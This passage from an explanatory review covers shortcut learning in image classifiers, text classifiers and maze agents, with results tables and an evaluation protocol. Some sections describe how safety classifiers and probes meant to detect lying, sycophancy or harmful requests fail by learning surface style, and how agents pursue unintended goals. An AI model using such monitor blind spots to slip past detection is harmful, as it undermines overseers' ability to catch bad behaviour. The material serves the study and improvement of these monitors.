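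Small differences in the table mean little because the figures come from several papers, and across those papers ordinary training scores from 60.0% to 74.9% on Waterbirds when it runs for long enough. Most of the networks are ResNet-50s from 2019 to 2022.

### Repairing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, while real photographs have many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two at once in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). Each picture shows an urban car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a truck. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training pictures, and both are misleading in only 0.25%.

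The accuracies below follow from the gaps that Li and colleagues published. The first column is for the training mix.

| Method | Training mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
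| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Last-layer retraining, both labels | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Just Train Twice, first network stopped after 1 pass | 95.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| Just Train Twice, stopped after 2 passes | 94.6% | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 34.0% |

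Group DRO with background labels gained almost 10 points on pictures where the background misleads, but lost 17 on pictures where the object does. Worst-group accuracy alone would not reveal this loss, because accuracy on the hardest pictures also improved. Last-layer retraining had similar but weaker effects, and even with both sets of labels it got fewer than half of the hardest pictures right. Its success on Waterbirds evidently does not carry over to every dataset.

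The two versions of Just Train Twice fail in opposite directions, and Li and colleagues found why. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The first network's errors therefore show whichever shortcut it relies on when training stops.

The same study's evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar one to every validation picture cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The effect of the watermark is large, but the claim that reducing reliance on texture increases reliance on the watermark rests on small changes. When the researchers retrained the last layer with stylised pictures, the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, a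 difference of only three pictures because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class. The overall loss from the watermark grew only from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, plus a classifier that predicts which alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars it scored 96.7% on the training mix and 90.8% when both cues were misleading. However, the engineer has to know the shortcuts in advance, and the alterations swapped backgrounds and objects, much as the researchers had done to build the dataset.

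### A protocol for judging a repair

1. **List at least two suspected nuisances before training.** For horses and cows, coat and background give eight groups. Label them in the validation and test sets even if the training set has no such labels.

2. **Split by source.** Put all pictures from one farm, camera or animal into the same set. Keep separate sets for learning features, refitting the last layer, choosing settings and the final test.

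3. **Collect enough exceptions.** With 100 pictures and a true accuracy of 90%, a group's result has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of eight such results will average about 86% even if all eight groups are equally easy, so a small test set makes any classifier look uneven. With 400 pictures per group, the standard error is 1.5 points.

4. **Choose settings and stopping points on the validation set,** by worst-group accuracy if the labels allow it. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a set as skewed as the training data would make this choice noisier. Open the test set once, after every choice is final.

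5. **Give the baselines the same effort.** Tune ordinary training, weighting by group size and last-layer retraining as thoroughly as the new method, and run each several times.

6. **Report every group before and after the repair.** Decide beforehand how much loss in any group is acceptable. Add an average weighted by how often each group will occur in use.

7. **Leave one nuisance out of the repair.** If the repair uses coat labels, check whether errors on unusual backgrounds have increased.

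8. **Change one condition at a time, then several together.** Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, sorted real photographs of vehicles and furniture by whether the texture, shape, pose, context or weather was unusual, and added artificially hidden objects. Strong data augmentation helped only marginally and sometimes hurt. A similar set for horses and cows would include swapped coats, wet coats, coats absent from training, distant animals and new backgrounds.

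## Text classifiers and trained agents

Text classifiers can also learn shortcuts. Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell computer code from ordinary prose, but all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The classifier could separate the training texts equally well by language or by whether they are code. Testing it on English code and Spanish prose shows which rule it learned, much as testing an image classifier on a sleek cat shows whether it relies on the animal's outline or its coat.

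### Feature strength

In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, ran this kind of test on 37 text features, each with two values, such as Spanish or English.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Surface | code, specific numbers, negation, asides in brackets |
| Style | language, jargon, hedging, first person, addressing the reader, figurative language, emotional tone, formality, sentence complexity, passive voice, acronyms |
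| Structure | questions, instructions, narrative, arguing a thesis, specificity, dates and times |
| Content | lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim), refusal, medical topic, the writer mentioning that it is an AI, mention of a particular city |
| Planted marks | a common word, an invented word, a random string, a fixed opening, a fixed ending, all capitals, leetspeak (digits in place of letters), a signature, an emoji |

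The features form 666 pairs, and the researchers could produce all four combinations of values for 663 of them. They trained on each of these pairs in both arrangements, for example Spanish code against English prose and then English code against Spanish prose, which gave 1,326 contests. One language model wrote the passages and another checked them.

The classifiers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The researchers either fine-tuned it to answer "X" or "Y" after reading a passage, or left it unchanged and trained a linear probe on its representation averaged over the passage.

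The result of a contest is the log-odds that the classifier follows feature A and not feature B, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. The study gives each feature a single number, its strength s, and predicts the result as

expected difference = s(A) − s(B)

Only the differences between strengths matter, as with chess ratings. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3 (invented figures), the expected difference would be 5 nats (units of natural log-odds), or odds of about 148 to 1 that the classifier goes by language.

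To test the formula, the researchers estimated the strengths from all pairs except one and predicted the winner of the remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with probes. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes.

A short calculation explains why the formula suits probes so well. Let the vector a be the shift that feature A causes in the average representation, and b the shift that feature B causes. One training class is centred on m + a + b and the other on m − a − b, so the probe points roughly along a + b. A test passage with A's value from the first class and B's from the second lies near m + a − b, and its score relative to the midpoint is

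(a − b)·(a + b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

Both features predict the training label perfectly, so the probe relies on the more available one, meaning the one that changes the representation more.

Fine-tuning is harder to explain. Planted marks were much stronger there than their effect on the average representation would suggest, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.63. One number per feature also doesn't fully describe the results. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

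### Lies are a weak feature

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and AI self-reference were among the weakest. This worries the researchers because developers train safety classifiers to catch such behaviour. If all the available examples of sycophancy come from conversations with users who want validation, a classifier may learn to detect those users and miss sycophancy towards anyone else.

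In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to separate false first-person passages from true third-person ones. They then tested it on a third-person passage in which every sentence was absurdly false. The model grouped that passage with the true ones, with odds of about 3,000 to 1.

The weakness may be partly due to the model's small size. In a model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, although only the harmful-advice feature became much stronger.

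Training examples that break the correlation helped here too. The researchers added one of the two missing combinations, labelled according to the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the other. It handled the untrained combination correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the two features differed in strength by more than about 12.7 nats, mostly with behaviours such as lying. When the exceptions were scattered, their number mattered more than their share of the training set.

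An AI research tool carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. Their main concern is the generated passages, which they only spot-checked.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar weakness using existing datasets. Probes trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones were more than 98% accurate on requests from the same sources, but detected only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two other collections. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless, but 83% to 100% after the requests were rephrased.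 This is good evidence that the probes had learned a style of request, and it doesn't depend on the rating formula.

### Naming the intended feature

An engineer can tell a language model which feature to use. In the Redwood study, the prompt described the intended feature and told the model to ignore everything else, both in training and in testing. This made most fine-tuned models rely more on the named feature, including most of those that had relied on the other one. When the prompt named code, the model trained on Spanish code and English prose sorted texts by whether they were code. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the method worked even when the intended feature was lying.

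The instruction barely changed the probes' results, although it came before the passage and could have influenced how the model represented it. The prompt apparently affects a fine-tuned model's answers more than its representation of the text. Someone who can't remove a correlation from the training data may therefore do better with fine-tuning than with a probe.

Results from older models are less encouraging. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) put 16 ambiguous examples in GPT-3's prompt, without further training. For the version trained to follow instructions, adding an instruction raised agreement with the dataset's usual label by 12 points on average, and agreement with an alternative such as length or topic by 24. But it rarely overcame a strong preference. In a task of judging whether one sentence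 implies another, it raised the use of genre (government report or fiction) from 29% to 71% and slightly lowered the use of word overlap. Prompts also had a limited effect on the shape bias of vision-language models.

Si and colleagues also found that models do not always use the surface cue. When sorting reviews, both versions of GPT-3 relied much more on sentiment than on length or final punctuation. Sentiment may be the more available feature for a language model.

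### When removing a shortcut helps

A model may not use every cue it represents. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a way to tell which cues are worth removing. The method, presented at the student workshop of the ACL conference, fits one probe for the task and another for the shortcut, then measures how far their weights point the same way:

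alignment = |w_task · w_shortcut| / (‖w_task‖ · ‖w_shortcut‖)

The alignment is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. The proposed remedy adds a penalty on this alignment to the training loss.

The study fine-tuned two language models with about a billion weights each. In two tasks, the models classified the sentiment of film reviews. The shortcut was capital letters for negative reviews in one task and a speaker label that differed between the classes in the other. In the third task, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, and the shortcut was the share of words the two sentences had in common. Each shortcut held in 99% of training examples. The table gives accuracy on test data where the shortcut was absent or uninformative, and the "drop" is how much lower this was than accuracy on data where the shortcut still worked.

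| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | Drop | With penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama 3.2 | 69.6% | 30.2 | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capital letters | Gemma 3 | 61.2% | 37.4 | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker label | Llama 3.2 | 86.0% | 14.0 | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker label | Gemma 3 | 88.2% | 11.5 | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 | 80.2% | 15.0 | 90.2% | 81.6% |
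| Word overlap | Gemma 3 | 81.3% | 13.0 | 91.3% | 81.6% |

Alignment was 0.28 and 0.23 for capital letters but below 0.01 for the speaker label, where the penalty had no effect. Singh concludes that low alignment indicates a shortcut that is present but fairly harmless, but the table doesn't support calling it harmless. The speaker label reduced accuracy almost as much as word overlap did, and Just Train Twice recovered a little of the loss. Low alignment may only show that a penalty on alignment has nothing to reduce.

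All four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be a remarkable coincidence in tests on 2,000 examples. The charts presented as repeated runs are headed "illustrative". An engineer should repeat the experiment before relying on the method.

A more direct check is to apply cue suppression to text, which *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates. One language model proposes surface patterns as small programs, and statistical tests keep those associated with a label. Another model then edits the pattern out while preserving the meaning, and the method measures how far the classifier's prediction shifts. In the sentence-implication task, BERT (an older language model) relied on nine of ten such patterns and its successor RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. In sentiment classification, the method found patterns correlated with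 the labels but none that the classifiers used, and training against those patterns did not help.

### Maze agents that followed colour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by rewarding it for results. In 2022 Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem, as if they had learned colour and ignored shape. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend.

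Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the picture for the agent in that test made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents preferred the line when it was green.

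Their explanation is that an agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid alone. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
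| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both and can choose the line. The apparent general preference for colour over shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

That choice varied with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and its training mazes. Among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, about as many preferred the red line as the green line when offered both. An agent's preference between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

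The channel account is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralisation. When the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, and the researchers could not explain why.

In other mazes, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross and then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, but this depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. The ranking of shapes and colours comes from 12 agents with one seed each, which is weak evidence given how much results varied by seed in the earlier maze.

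Chess-style ratings fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices also predicted its preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Agents retrained on a second goal kept some preference for features of the first, and if the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

### Where the comparison with texture breaks down

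In text, the closest match to an animal's fur is a feature such as leetspeak or the language a passage is written in, which runs through the whole passage as fur covers most of the animal. Lying is a poor match for the animal's outline, because the outline is in the picture but whether a sentence is false depends on facts outside the text. A classifier that lacks those facts cannot learn the intended rule, even from well-balanced data.

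The preference for colour in the maze is also less consistent across training runs than the texture bias of image classifiers. Kalischek and colleagues got similar results from repeated runs, so an engineer can expect a retrained image classifier to keep roughly the same bias. A retrained maze agent may pursue a different object, so testing a single agent reveals little about the training method.
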